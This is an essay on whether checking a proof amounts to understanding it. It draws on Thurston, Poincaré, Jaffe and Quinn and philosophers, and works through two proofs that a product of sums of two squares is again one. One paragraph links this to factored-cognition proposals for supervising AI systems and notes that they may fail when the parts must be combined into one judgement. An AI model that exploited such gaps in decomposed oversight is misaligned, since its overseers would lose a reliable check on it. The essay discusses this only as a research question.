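# Mathematical understanding beyond formal proof, and whether written steps transmit it

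## What it means to check a proof and to understand it

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement follows from things mathematicians already accept. Checking a proof means confirming that each step follows from what came before. Understanding it means, roughly, grasping why the steps are there and being able to use, adapt or rebuild the proof. Mathematicians have long reported that a person can check a proof completely and still not understand it. Many add that people convey understanding more easily in conversation than on paper. The best-known statement of this view is in the topologist William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*.

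The difference between checking a proof and understanding it used to concern mostly teachers and philosophers. Now Harriss and Stange (2026), in *Mathematical Illustration*, ask what mathematicians would gain if a language model produced a proof of a famous conjecture that could be rigorously verified but gave nobody any insight. They write after the Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement signed by thousands of mathematicians. It describes understanding, clarity and judgment as products of mathematics, alongside its results.

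### Formal proofs and written proofs

A formal proof is a sequence of statements in a formal language, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a fixed rule. The rules concern only the shapes of the symbols, so a machine can check the proof without any knowledge of the subject. Mathematicians write and check these proofs in software called proof assistants, such as Lean.

A written proof, the kind mathematicians publish, uses ordinary language and symbols and leaves gaps that the reader must fill. On what philosophers call the Standard View, a written proof is correct when somebody could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue against this view. They do not dispute that good written proofs can usually be formalized, but they deny that this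 is what makes them valuable. They also cite the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's criterion of "transferability", by which a relevant expert should become convinced of a theorem just by considering each step of its proof. Expertise matters here because a person checking a written proof has to fill its gaps, while a machine checking a formal proof needs no expertise.

In *Mathematical Understanding*, the logician Jeremy Avigad (2026) raises a difficulty for the Standard View that also blurs the line between checking and understanding. Formal proofs can be enormously long, and a single error invalidates them, so it is unclear how a reader's verdict on a few pages of prose could be reliable evidence that a correct formal proof exists. One answer, Avigad suggests, is that people gain confidence in written proofs by understanding them rather than by checking them formally. If that is right, only a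 machine checks a proof with no understanding. A mathematician who complains of having verified every line without understanding the proof must have understood enough to fill each gap, and is missing something larger.

Mathematicians often also use the terms "intuition" and "tacit knowledge" when they try to describe understanding. Intuition is fast, fluent judgement about mathematics, made without conscious derivation. Thurston describes it as sensing something without knowing where it comes from. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, and perhaps cannot state.

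At least some tacit mathematical knowledge can be stated explicitly, even if no one has yet done so, as an example from Euclid shows. To prove that an exterior angle of a triangle is greater than either opposite interior angle, Euclid constructs a copy of the interior angle and takes it as obvious that the copy lies inside the exterior one. He cites no axiom or earlier proposition for this. Readers saw it in the diagram, and for some two thousand years they drew such inferences fairly reliably without a stated rule. Then the philosopher Kenneth Manders noticed that these inferences depend only on features that survive a slightly careless drawing, such as which side of a line a point falls on, and never on exact lengths or angles. Avigad, Edward Dean and John Mumma built on this to give an explicit analysis of the skill involved.

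### One theorem, two proofs

The number 5 is a sum of two squares, 2² + 1², and so is 13, which is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is a sum of two squares in two ways, as 8² + 1² and as 7² + 4². Diophantus of Alexandria knew this in the third century and, as Thomas Heath recounts in *From Aristarchus to Diophantus*, used these numbers to produce four right-angled triangles with the same hypotenuse, 65. In general, if two whole numbers are each a sum of two integer squares, so is their product. Avigad uses this theorem to show how much two proofs of the same result can differ.

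Theorem: if x and y are each a sum of two integer squares, then so is xy.

The algebraic proof begins by writing x = a² + b² and y = c² + d². Then:

xy = (a² + b²)(c² + d²)

= a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²

= a²c² − 2abcd + b²d² + a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²

= (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone who knows school algebra can check this. The second line multiplies out the brackets, the third adds and subtracts the same quantity, 2abcd, and the fourth collects the terms into two squares. With a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2, the identity gives 4² + 7² = 65. A proof assistant can confirm the identity with a single command that expands both sides and compares them.

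Yet the proof, in Avigad's words, "leaves the result mysterious". Adding and subtracting 2abcd is legitimate, but so is adding and subtracting any other term, and the only apparent reason for choosing 2abcd is that the next line works out. A reader who has checked all four lines may have no idea why 65 can be written as a sum of two squares in two ways. Most such readers also couldn't say whether the theorem holds for sums of three squares. It doesn't, because 3 is 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 is 2² + 1² + 0², but their product, 15, is not a sum of three integer squares.

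The other proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are ordinary integers and i is a number whose square is −1. One adds and multiplies them as in ordinary algebra, replacing i² by −1. Since −i also has the square −1, any correct calculation using addition and multiplication stays correct when every i is changed to −i.

That symmetry is the idea behind the whole proof. For a Gaussian integer α = a + bi, the conjugate α′ is a − bi, the number that results from the swap. Since swapping throughout a calculation preserves its correctness, the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates: (αβ)′ = α′β′. Now define the norm of α as α times its conjugate:

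N(α) = αα′ = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² − i²b² = a² + b²

So "sum of two squares" and "norm of a Gaussian integer" are two descriptions of the same numbers. And the norm of a product is the product of the norms, because one can reorder the factors:

N(αβ) = αβ · α′β′ = αα′ · ββ′ = N(α)N(β)

The proof is now one sentence. If x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is a sum of two squares.

The reader now knows where the formula comes from, which the algebra did not show. Multiplying a + bi by c + di gives (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, so the two expressions that the algebraic proof introduced without explanation are the two parts of a product. The reader can also see why 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways. The number 5 is the norm of both 2 + i and its conjugate 2 − i. Multiplying each by 3 + 2i, whose norm is 13, gives 4 + 7i and 8 + i.

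Diophantus's triangles follow too. Squaring a Gaussian integer squares its norm, and (8 + i)² = 63 + 16i, so 63² + 16² = 65². The square of 4 + 7i gives the triangle with sides 33, 56 and 65 in the same way. The other two are enlargements of the triangles 3, 4, 5 and 5, 12, 13, which come from squaring 2 + i and 3 + 2i. A reader who has only the algebraic identity could derive all of this from it but would have little reason to try.

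The method also extends to new problems. With a square root of −2 in place of i, the same argument shows that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2·4². Mathematicians later found similar identities for sums of four and of eight squares, which correspond to larger number systems, the quaternions and the octonions.

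The norm proof contains no more logic than the algebraic one, since writing out N(αβ) = N(α)N(β) in terms of a, b, c and d gives the old identity again, including the 2abcd terms. Understanding depends on the reader's background as well as on the text. Someone could verify each line about conjugates as a formal trick and understand the identity no better, while a number theorist would recognize the norm at once in the algebraic proof.

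Avigad reports that people who meet the norm proof typically have an "aha moment", and that even experts feel some warmth towards it. These reactions are weak evidence of understanding, since a feeling of understanding can be mistaken. The tasks with triangles and the sums a² + 2b² are better evidence, because a reader either can or cannot do them. Avigad treats understanding in terms of such abilities, while Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, define it as reconstructing the plan behind a proof.

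### Poincaré on the order of the steps

Henri Poincaré gave the classic statement of the distinction in a 1905 essay, *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*. He imagined a logician cutting a proof into a very large number of elementary operations, and a reader who checks each one and finds it correct. The reader may even memorize them all in the inventor's order, but Poincaré concluded that such a reader still would not possess whatever gives the proof its unity. He compared this reader to a spectator at a chess game who knows only how the pieces move. The spectator can confirm that every move is legal but has no idea why the player chose it over the many others the rules allowed.

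Three years later, in a passage quoted by Hamami and Morris, he made the point using syllogisms, meaning single deductive steps. He allows that for some people, understanding a proof means only being convinced of each step. Most people also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another". The term 2abcd is a small example of the problem, since it is a legal move whose purpose the spectator cannot see.

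Bourbaki, the French group that rebuilt much of mathematics on axioms and, as Harriss and Stange note, explicitly rejected figures and images, made almost the same point. In a 1950 text that Hamami and Morris quote, Bourbaki wrote that someone who has only verified the deductions step by step, without seeking the ideas that led to this chain and not another, has not really understood the proof. Since Bourbaki and a mathematician famously fond of intuition agree on this, the experience they describe is probably common. Their agreement does not settle what someone who has only checked the steps is missing. Hamami and Morris also cite the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who finds it hard to say precisely what understanding a proof means.

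Poincaré did not think intuition could replace checking either. His counterexample was a continuous function with no derivative, which is an unbroken curve without tangents. Earlier mathematicians would have called this obviously impossible. He explained that we cannot picture a curve without giving it some width, and we can always picture a thin straight band touching a thin curved band without crossing it, so we assume every curve has a tangent. He held that only logic gives certainty. But he thought intuition lets the inventor see the goal from a distance, and he insisted that a reader following the inventor's steps needs it too.

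### Three claims

Mathematicians who talk about understanding tend to run several claims together. Three of them need separate evidence:

1. Understanding a proof is more than checking it.
2. Text carries less of that understanding than personal contact does.
3. What text loses, nobody can recover by asking explicit questions with checkable answers.

Even if understanding a proof takes more than checking it, text may still convey that understanding well. A reader may learn entirely from the written norm proof how to find a right-angled triangle by squaring a Gaussian integer. If every proof were presented that well, papers could convey everything, and mathematicians would not need to meet to share their understanding.

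Even if papers do convey less than conversation, explicit questions might make up the difference. Suppose a reader has only the algebraic proof and a list of sub-questions, which are smaller questions whose answers help with the larger one and can be checked separately. Is there a number system in which a² + b² factors? What happens to a product there when every i becomes −i? What are the two parts of (a + bi)(c + di)? Each answer takes a line or two to verify, and together they amount to the norm proof. In that case, the paper did convey less than a good conversation would have, but what was missing was a set of questions the reader had not thought to ask.

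Plato's *Meno*, with which Avigad opens, is a much older example of the same possibility. Socrates leads a slave to a theorem of geometry by asking him questions, but Socrates already knows the theorem. Similarly, only someone already close to the idea of the Gaussian integers would think to ask the question about factoring a² + b² in the imagined list above. A defender of the third claim can therefore reply that the understanding is still implicit, now in the choice of questions. Asking someone who lacks the understanding to find the right questions would be a harder test than asking someone who has it to write them down.

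The third claim matters to people who design ways to supervise AI systems. One of their main proposals, explored in research on factored cognition, is to split work that humans judge badly into small steps that they can judge well. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that existing methods of this kind may fail when someone has to combine the pieces into an overall judgement. If understanding is hard to split this way even in mathematics, where single steps are unusually easy to check, the approach looks less likely to work in other fields.

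## What mathematicians report: Thurston's account and its critics

Most of the evidence offered for these claims is testimony from mathematicians about how they think, read and explain. Thurston's is quoted most often. He wrote his 1994 essay to answer criticism of his own conduct, which explains some of what he chose to report and is a reason to discount a little of it.

### The complaint against Thurston

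Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist at Harvard, and Frank Quinn, a topologist at Virginia Tech, worried that mathematicians had begun to publish too much without proof. In their 1993 paper *Theoretical Mathematics*, they compared conjectures and intuitive arguments to theory in physics, and rigorous proof to experiment. They welcomed speculation as long as its authors labelled it as such, but objected to mathematicians who sketched an argument, called the result a theorem and took full credit.

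They argued that this can leave a "dead area" behind. Mathematicians don't give credit twice for one result, so anyone who supplies the missing proof is seen as only filling in the details of somebody else's theorem. The same work would have made that person's reputation if the first author had called the statement a conjecture. As a result, few people take on the work, and everyone else has to guess which parts of the literature they can build on.

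Jaffe and Quinn used Thurston as one of their examples. He worked on 3-manifolds, which are spaces that look like ordinary three-dimensional space close up. In the mid-1970s he conjectured that every 3-manifold splits in a standard way into pieces that each have one of eight kinds of geometry. Two or three years later he had a proof for a large class of them, the Haken manifolds. Jaffe and Quinn called this a grand insight with "beautiful but insufficient hints". They wrote that Thurston had never published the whole proof, and that for many investigators the claim became "a roadblock rather than an inspiration".

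### A different question

Thurston began by changing the question, and discussed his publication record later. He wrote that anyone who asks how mathematicians prove theorems assumes that they share one settled theory and practice of proof, and that progress consists of proving theorems. He preferred to ask how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics", and he admitted that this wording was leading.

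The new question changes what counts as success. Thurston rejected a model in which mathematicians start from axioms, pick out important statements and try to prove or disprove each one. He objected that this leaves out where the questions come from. The model also treats a theorem as valuable even if nobody understands it, whereas he thought that even a whole series of theorems is wasted if nobody else learns them. He compared the mistake to that of new computer users who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for the list.

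So far Thurston has stated his values, and Jaffe and Quinn could have accepted most of them. He then gives testimony about how he came to understand particular pieces of mathematics.

### Many ways to think of a derivative

The derivative of a function measures how fast its value changes. Thurston listed seven ways to think of it and remarked that the list had no reason to stop. For example, the derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6. Someone thinking symbolically gets the 6 from the rule that the derivative of xⁿ is nxⁿ⁻¹, which gives 2x for x². Someone thinking geometrically sees a line of slope 6 touching the curve at x = 3. The derivative is also a speed, since an object that has travelled t² metres after t seconds is moving at 6 metres per second when t is 3.

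The derivative also gives the best straight-line approximation to a function near a point. Near x = 3, for example, x² is close to 9 + 6(x − 3). At x = 3.01 the approximation gives 9.06, and the true value is 9.0601. Another way to think of the derivative is to imagine looking at the curve through stronger and stronger microscopes until it looks straight.

Thurston remembered absorbing each of these as something new, practising with it, and then reconciling it with the others. He insisted that they are ways of thinking, not rival definitions. He wrote that the differences between them start to disappear once they are translated into precise, formal terms. The difference between the two proofs about sums of two squares also disappears under such a translation.

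Number 37 on his list describes the derivative as a "Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle" that gives a certain flat connection. Roughly, a vertical number line stands over each point where the function is defined, and the graph marks one height on each line. A connection is a rule for deciding which heights on neighbouring lines count as level with each other. One can choose the rule so that the graph counts as level everywhere. Stating that rule requires knowing how much the graph's height changes for a small step in any direction, which is the derivative. Some geometers presumably find this picture helpful. Thurston offered it partly as a warning that "one person's clear mental image is another person's intimidation".

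### A misprint, and reading between the lines

Thurston's third entry is the textbook definition, and it contains a mistake. The definition should run as follows: f′(x) = d if and only if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, whenever 0 < |Δx| < δ,

|(f(x + Δx) − f(x))/Δx − d| < ε

The fraction is the average slope over a step of length Δx. The definition requires this slope to be within any chosen distance ε of d if the step is short enough (under δ). Both the preprint of Thurston's essay and the copy with the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society's heading have δ as the last symbol, where it should be ε.

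Taken literally, this makes the definition wrong. The function f(x) = x has slope 1 everywhere, but d = 100 also meets the printed condition with δ = 100, because the fraction always equals 1, which differs from 100 by only 99. The same argument works for any other value of d, so every number would be the derivative of x.

Mathematicians probably read past the slip or correct it without noticing. A careful reader who had never heard of derivatives could tell that something was wrong, because the printed definition introduces ε and never uses it. But either of two δs might be the misprint. Changing the wrong one to ε gives a condition that d = 100 still satisfies, so choosing the right one takes some idea of what the definition is for. This is an easy case, since calculus textbooks give the correct version and a reader may remember it.

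When Thurston read a paper in a field he knew, he concentrated on the thoughts "between the lines". He might look over several paragraphs of formulas and decide that the authors were putting in enough machinery to carry a certain idea. Once he had the idea, he often felt he could write out the formal argument himself more easily than he could work out what they had written. He compared a paper to the 16-page manual for a new toaster, which people who understand toasters don't read before plugging it in. He thought the same formulas explain little to people outside the field and can even mislead them.

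Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, describes a similar ability in *There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs*, but he says more about how people acquire it. He sets out three stages, in which people first work without rigour, then learn to work rigorously, and finally return to intuition with the theory to back it up. A mathematician at the last stage can write an argument with many local errors that is sound overall, because good intuition keeps the errors from spreading. Without that intuition, the same errors may lead to nonsense. Tao still considers rigour necessary, because he thinks it destroys bad intuitions and leaves the good ones.

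### Why paper is slow

Thurston began his explanation of what papers lose with the claim that people do mathematics with several separate mental faculties, which work together only loosely. One is language, as when people remember the quadratic formula as a chant. He suggested that calculus students write x³ = 3x² because they need a verb and "=" is the only one they have in the language of symbols. Another is vision, together with the sense of space and movement. He also listed logic; intuition, association and metaphor; trained responses, such as his routine for turning a knot diagram into algebra; and the sense of a process unfolding in time.

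The common language of mathematics conveys some of these modes of thinking efficiently and others badly. People are also poor at turning a spatial idea back into a flat picture, which Thurston called inverse vision. He thought this was why mathematicians have fewer and worse figures in their books than in their heads.

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard had collected similar reports half a century earlier. Harriss and Stange recount that he questioned many of his contemporaries, not only the famous ones, for a book he published in 1945. They often reported thinking in visual or even bodily form, and many said they did not think directly in words or symbols. Thurston called his own education idiosyncratic, but these mathematicians described their thinking in similar terms. All of these reports rely on introspection, though, and a person who notices a mental picture while solving a problem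 can't tell by introspection whether the picture helped.

Even if the pictures matter, people may not need to meet to share them. Thurston helped the Geometry Center in Minnesota develop mathematical videos, and Harriss and Stange note that the center's videos have since gathered millions of views. Part of what papers lack may just be illustration, which anybody can record and send.

After someone proves a significant theorem, Thurston wrote, colleagues within the subfield can often explain the solution to one another in minutes. Explaining it to the same people in a talk takes an hour, and they need a few hours or perhaps days to read and understand the 15- or 20-page paper. In private, people gesture, draw and make sound effects, and they respond to each other, so both sides can concentrate on "what needs the most attention". Speakers at talks are more formal and often keep to a plan, while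 audiences are bad at asking the questions that most of them have in mind. In papers, writers translate their ideas into symbols and logic, and readers try to translate them back.

Thurston measured none of this. He treated the conversation, the talk and the paper as three ways of passing on the same proof, but people may learn different things from each. A reader who spends two days with a paper may know every lemma, while a colleague who spends ten minutes at a blackboard may have the main idea and a justified confidence about the rest. If so, the conversation is quicker partly because it leaves the colleague to work out the details later.

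By Thurston's own account, meeting in person isn't enough either. Most of the audience at an average colloquium, a talk for mathematicians from many subfields, gets little of value. They may get lost in the first five minutes and sit silently through the other fifty-five. They don't share the speaker's background, the concepts and habits of thought that Thurston called infrastructure. His estimates of minutes, hours and days apply only to people who already have that background.

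He also thought that a field's written record slowly changes how its members think. A group of mathematicians in regular contact can keep a set of ideas alive for years, even though their papers are much more symbolic and formal than their thinking. Newcomers take what they read and hear more literally. Since formal machinery is easier to record, it gradually replaces other ways of thinking.

Thurston saw two things working against this. Younger mathematicians keep rediscovering the insights, and sometimes someone coins a good name. Without the word "manifold", he pointed out, one has to explain that near any solution of certain equations there are coordinates given by five functions of three variables, and that at least one of ten determinants is not zero, with one determinant for each choice of three of the five functions. A good definition works as well in print as in speech, so this remedy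 doesn't require mathematicians to meet.

### Foliations: full papers and an empty field

Thurston then compared two episodes from his own career. These episodes are better evidence than his impressions of how long a proof takes to explain, because other people witnessed them.

Thurston first worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers. He once described a foliation as a manifold made from a striped fabric with infinitely thin stripes. In the early 1970s he proved several major theorems, including one that gives the exact condition for a manifold to have a foliation. He wrote what he called respectable papers and published at least the most important results, though he built up a backlog of unpublished ones. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field. People told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field, and graduate students stopped going into it.

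Thurston blamed the way he had written, not a lack of interesting problems in the subject. His style was conventional and formidable, and it relied on readers sharing his background, though the subject was too young to have a standard one. He occasionally included a cryptic hint, such as the remark that the Godbillon–Vey invariant measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation, which stayed mysterious to most readers. He also blamed himself for misjudging what colleagues wanted. He had thought they wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to have theorems left to prove, since mathematicians get credit for proving them.

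Laudenbach and Papadopoulos (2019), in *W. P. Thurston and French Mathematics*, confirm that the field emptied. France was then the world centre for foliations, with a strong group at Orsay. They write that Thurston solved all the major open problems in four or five years, and that the Orsay group eventually disappeared as a result. They also support his view that work remained. In the introduction to the 1976 paper that supposedly finished the subject, Thurston called for more research using his predecessors' geometric methods, because his own method made the foliations hard to picture. Other mathematicians have recently returned to some of his problems and found unexpected results.

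But Laudenbach and Papadopoulos attribute the decline to his having solved the big problems, and say nothing there about how he wrote. Their history also records that in 1972 Thurston visited Orsay and lectured on foliations to several of the young researchers working on them, then went to a conference on the subject in the Swiss Alps. This fits poorly with his explanation, because the people who later left the field had not been depending on his papers alone.

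### Three-manifolds: informal notes and a growing field

He did almost the reverse with 3-manifolds. His approach relied on hyperbolic geometry, which most topologists then regarded as an arcane side branch, and it took them a while just to see what the geometrization conjecture meant. He taught a graduate course and tried to communicate his real thoughts in the notes he wrote for it. The mailing list for the notes grew to about 1,200 people, who received a new instalment every couple of months. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos write that colleagues in France photocopied and bound the notes chapter by chapter and left them in the office of the Orsay topology group. Mathematicians visiting from all over the country had to stop there to sign papers, so the whole French topology community came to know about the notes.

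In the summer of 1980, an American Mathematical Society workshop at Bowdoin College in Maine brought together people from topology, dynamical systems and another neighbouring field. Thurston found that he could explain some parts of his proof to the topologists in two minutes, while the analysts would have needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. The reverse was true of other parts. Many more parts should have taken two minutes, but nobody there had the background to follow them in under an hour.

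This comparison is cleaner than the one between conversation and paper because the speaker, the theorem and the setting stayed the same and only the listeners' background changed. By his estimate, the time needed changed about thirtyfold. If that is roughly right, shared background may account for much of what people credit to personal contact. The comparison doesn't show whether people can get that background from reading.

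Thurston thought the effort had succeeded. By 1994 many mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject, and research was thriving. He had deliberately been slow to publish proofs of all the results he could prove, and others found their own proofs and earned the credit. He concluded that mathematicians had needed his ways of thinking more than his proof for Haken manifolds.

Thurston's notes were themselves text, and they reached far more people than he could have talked to, so this is not simply a story about the failure of text, as people sometimes tell it. But the notes took readers a great deal of work. By his summary, readers typically replied that the notes were inspiring and beautiful, but that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. Few people got through the harder parts until much later. When he did write papers with the substantive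 parts of the proof, he received almost no feedback.

A seminar at Orsay shows both sides of this. In 1976–77 its members worked through an earlier set of Thurston's notes, on surfaces, which gave definitions, pictures and statements of results but left the proofs for later. Thurston did not attend that year. The members got stuck on a step where they had to attach one space to another as its boundary, and they wrote to him for help. According to Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, they had a complete answer only when he came to a session in 1978. A year later the group published a fuller account as a book, which drew many young mathematicians into the subject. Thurston's presence helped where the notes were incomplete, and people who had not been there could then learn the theory from the book.

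The two fields differed in too many ways to tell which difference explains their different outcomes. When Thurston worked on 3-manifolds, he changed his writing style, taught more, left more theorems for others and was more famous, and 3-manifolds may simply have been the richer subject. Still, the two cases are hard to reconcile with Jaffe and Quinn's theory, under which the field where he published his main theorems should have prospered and the one with the missing proof should have died. If Thurston's account is right, the opposite happened.

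Thurston also disagrees with Jaffe and Quinn about the facts. Jaffe and Quinn wrote that the unpublished proof blocked many investigators. Thurston replied that mathematicians had quickly accepted and used the theorem, and that nobody in the field had told him they needed details they couldn't get. But people who felt blocked might well not have told him. He did expect the proof to have only temporary logical value, and he was right that a general proof would probably not come from extending it. Grigory Perelman proved the whole geometrization conjecture in 2002 by a different method.

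### What Thurston did not claim

Thurston wanted mathematicians to take more care and to make their proofs so clear and simple that any weakness would be easy to find. He said explicitly that he did not want weaker standards of proof, though readers who know him only from quotations may take him for an opponent of rigour or of writing. He thought formalizing mathematics by computer was a very worthwhile project, even though he considered formal proofs "mostly irrelevant" for the time being.

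Thurston also limited his claim about documents to his own part of mathematics. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he doubted that some results everyone took for granted had been established. When he asked, people could explain them or refer him to someone who could. They also knew which published theorems were false. He concluded that the community held the knowledge and that the written documents "were not really primary". But his field was geometry, where it is hard to write in a way that reflects how people think. He had the impression that documents in more algebraic fields come much closer to capturing what mathematicians know and how they think.

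Thurston thought people could learn ways of thinking from texts as well as from each other. He listed learning a way of thinking "from a person or text" among the pleasures of mathematics, and he regretted not having published as much as he should.

### Jaffe and Quinn's answer

In *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn accepted Thurston's argument that the formal language of papers suits real people badly, and they agreed that papers are a poor way to introduce a subject. But they thought he was describing the understanding that a teacher hopes to give students, which is enough to appreciate a result but usually not enough to apply or extend it. They called papers "the whetstones which give the final edge to mastery". They also warned him against generalizing from his own case, because a mathematician of his extraordinary power might get by on informal channels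 when others could not.

The dispute is about what conversation transmits. If people understand a proof when they can use, adapt or rebuild it, then Jaffe and Quinn were saying that informal contact mostly gives them something less, an appreciation of it. The growth of research on 3-manifolds suggests that they went too far, since people can't do research with appreciation alone. But those researchers also had the notes, and many had spent weeks in seminars filling in details, which seems to have sharpened their understanding.

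Both sides appealed to Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles had announced in June 1993. Thurston cited it as a case where experts believed a proof was basically correct because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. In December 1993, when the details were still inconclusive, Jaffe and Quinn replied that the experts themselves had said only the details could settle the matter. "In any case the written documents really are primary," they wrote. The experts had been right about the general approach, but it took a line-by-line reading to find a serious gap in the proof. Wiles needed another year and Richard Taylor's help to get around it.

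### Other witnesses

The Bulletin invited other mathematicians to respond, and most wrote about physics, credit or Jaffe and Quinn's tone, but a few discussed understanding. Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, pointed out that W. V. D. Hodge's proof of his theory of harmonic forms was essentially faulty because he did not know enough analysis. Better analysts supplied correct proofs, and mathematicians still credited Hodge with the idea. By Atiyah's account, Hodge had grasped something of great value without a correct proof, which is the reverse of a reader having a correct proof but missing the idea.

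Saunders Mac Lane, an algebraist, recalled comparing working methods with Atiyah on a roof in Riyadh one evening in 1982. Mac Lane started from definitions, calculated with them and looked for what might be true. Atiyah thought hard about some vague situation and reached the definitions only at the end. They agreed completely that the goal was theorems with proofs. Mac Lane concluded that mathematicians think in sharply different ways but share a standard for the result. That fits Thurston's list of ways to think about the derivative, and it also suggests that papers look the way they do because a written proof may be the one thing that people who think so differently can all use.

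Armand Borel, of the Institute for Advanced Study, was less friendly to Thurston. He thought that a lack of solid foundations had probably harmed Thurston's programme, and he said it was the only one of his examples that nobody had yet put right. Borel also recalled that he had once felt comfortable with Élie Cartan's work on differential forms, but after learning the modern approach he could hardly understand what he had thought he understood. Every mathematician in the exchange relies on a sense of having understood something, and Borel reports that his own had misled him.

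The historian Jeremy Gray argued that people who work far from the main centres can't easily find out how the experts discount or interpret a claim, and so may rely on it unwisely. Jaffe and Quinn added in their answer that people can be far away in time as well as in space. Thurston could resolve his doubts at Berkeley by asking around, but Gray's isolated readers have only the documents. Even if conversation conveys more than documents do, it reaches fewer people, and a field that relied on it entirely would lose whatever its members did not pass on before they retired.

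David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to start a machine-learning company, shares many of Thurston's values, but his experience supports an argument made by Thurston's opponents. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) contrasts "official math", the deduction of theorems from axioms, with "secret math", the human work of inventing and making sense of it. He says that his best theorem is one he never wrote down. He announced it in an informal remark on the last slide of a conference talk and hoped that someone younger would work it out. He now thinks this was stupid, because claiming the result removed anyone's incentive to write it up. Jaffe and Quinn had described the same thing happening to whole areas of mathematics.

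Bessis's second-best theorem appeared in a preprint that he never submitted to a journal. He writes that stating and proving the theorem were easy, and that the hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He never wrote the hundreds of pages of preliminaries, but other mathematicians have cited the preprint dozens of times, and a 700-page book now contains his language and many of the missing details. In this case, writing seems to have conveyed what he considers the real innovation well, probably because he had managed to turn it into definitions. His field is largely algebraic, and Thurston expected documents to work better in such fields.

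### How far to trust mathematicians on mathematics

In *As Thurston Says?*, Gila Hanna, who studies mathematics education, and the philosopher Brendan Larvor object to how other scholars use this testimony. They counted over 900 citations of Thurston's essay across its four printings, including some in their own earlier work. Thurston was defending himself against the charge that he had taken credit for a theorem he had not proved, one of the more serious accusations a mathematician can face. Hanna and Larvor suspect that many authors instead quote him as though he were passing on the collective wisdom of top researchers. They add that people skilled at something can misunderstand how they do it, and that for nearly any opinion about proof one can find an equally eminent mathematician who holds the opposite. Thurston himself had warned against assuming that proof is a uniform practice, though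 people rarely quote that line. Harriss and Stange accept the criticism and admit that their own history also goes from one famous name to the next.

Hanna and Larvor review several surveys to show how much mathematicians differ. In one, Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein gave 112 mathematicians a short proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem, which states that if finitely many points do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof came from *Proofs from the Book*, whose editors chose its proofs for their elegance. The mathematicians rated how well each of twenty adjectives described the proof, and their ratings divided them into three groups. The first thought it beautiful, precise and useful, the second thought it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and the third gave it low marks for everything. A majority rated its beauty below the midpoint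 of the scale. Neither area of expertise nor career stage explained the differences.

When Inglis and Aberdein repeated the survey, they told half the participants where the proof came from. On average, pure mathematicians who knew the source found the proof more beautiful than those who did not. Hanna and Larvor take this to mean that mathematicians, like other people, adjust their opinions to their group. This also bears on testimony about understanding, because if mathematicians learn that they ought to admire a certain proof, they can also learn that they ought to say understanding comes from conversation and not from papers.

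Taste may be an unfair test, but mathematicians also disagree about whether a proof is correct. Inglis and three colleagues showed 109 of them an undergraduate-level argument for the familiar fact that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. Twenty-nine called it valid and 80 called it invalid, and those who rejected it gave three different reasons. Some may have read it quickly, or called it valid because they could easily repair it, much as people do with Thurston's δ.

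Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos asked professors about inferences from graphs. Suppose a lecturer draws the graph of x − sin x. Very few of the professors would accept a conclusion that depends on how accurately the graph is drawn, such as that the curve crosses the axis precisely at zero. A little more than half would accept one that holds even if the graph is drawn carelessly, such as that a curve that always rises can't cross the axis twice. Manders found the same distinction in Euclid. The professors split almost evenly over whether the second kind of inference belongs in a proof, at least in an undergraduate class.

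These surveys make it unsafe to generalize from any single mathematician. They are also weak evidence against Thurston's confidence in the "good human processes" for checking proofs, because the participants read alone and he was describing what a community achieves by talking. None of the surveys examined whether understanding is more than checking, or whether papers convey less than conversation. Hanna and Larvor concede that the disagreements turned up only after extensive searches, in fairly obscure corners, and that mathematicians agree about a great deal.

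They also argue that Thurston's reasoning strictly applies only to pioneering work, where one person is ahead of everyone who could check it. That seems right about his defence of his own record but wrong about his remarks on minutes, hours and days, which concern ordinary results that circulate among people who already share a background.

Another difficulty is that these mathematicians don't all mean the same thing by "understanding." The topologist René Thom wrote in his 1994 response that it is unethical to use a result without understanding its proof, by which he meant thoroughly knowing all the arguments in the written proof. Thurston meant something one can have while skipping most of the text. A count of mathematicians who say that understanding matters would group the two together despite this difference.

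People's concessions are more informative when they hurt their own case. Jaffe and Quinn granted that papers introduce a subject badly, even though they were defending the written record. Thurston, while defending his informal style, reported that it made weeks of work for seminars. Together, these concessions make it fairly believable that newcomers learn a subject poorly from conventional papers alone, but the testimony about experts conflicts.

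Nobody in the exchange said whether explicit questions could make up for what papers leave out. Thurston came closest when he remarked that in conversation people can concentrate on what needs the most attention. Listeners do that largely by asking questions. His readers did something similar when they wrote to tell him which section had held them up for three weeks.

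## Philosophical accounts of understanding a proof

Mathematicians such as Thom and Thurston mean different things by "understanding" a proof. Philosophers have tried to define the word more precisely, mostly in the past twenty years, and their definitions differ on what a written proof would have to convey. If understanding a proof means grasping its plan, a few sentences might be enough to convey it, but if it means having a trained skill, the reader probably needs practice, whoever does the explaining.

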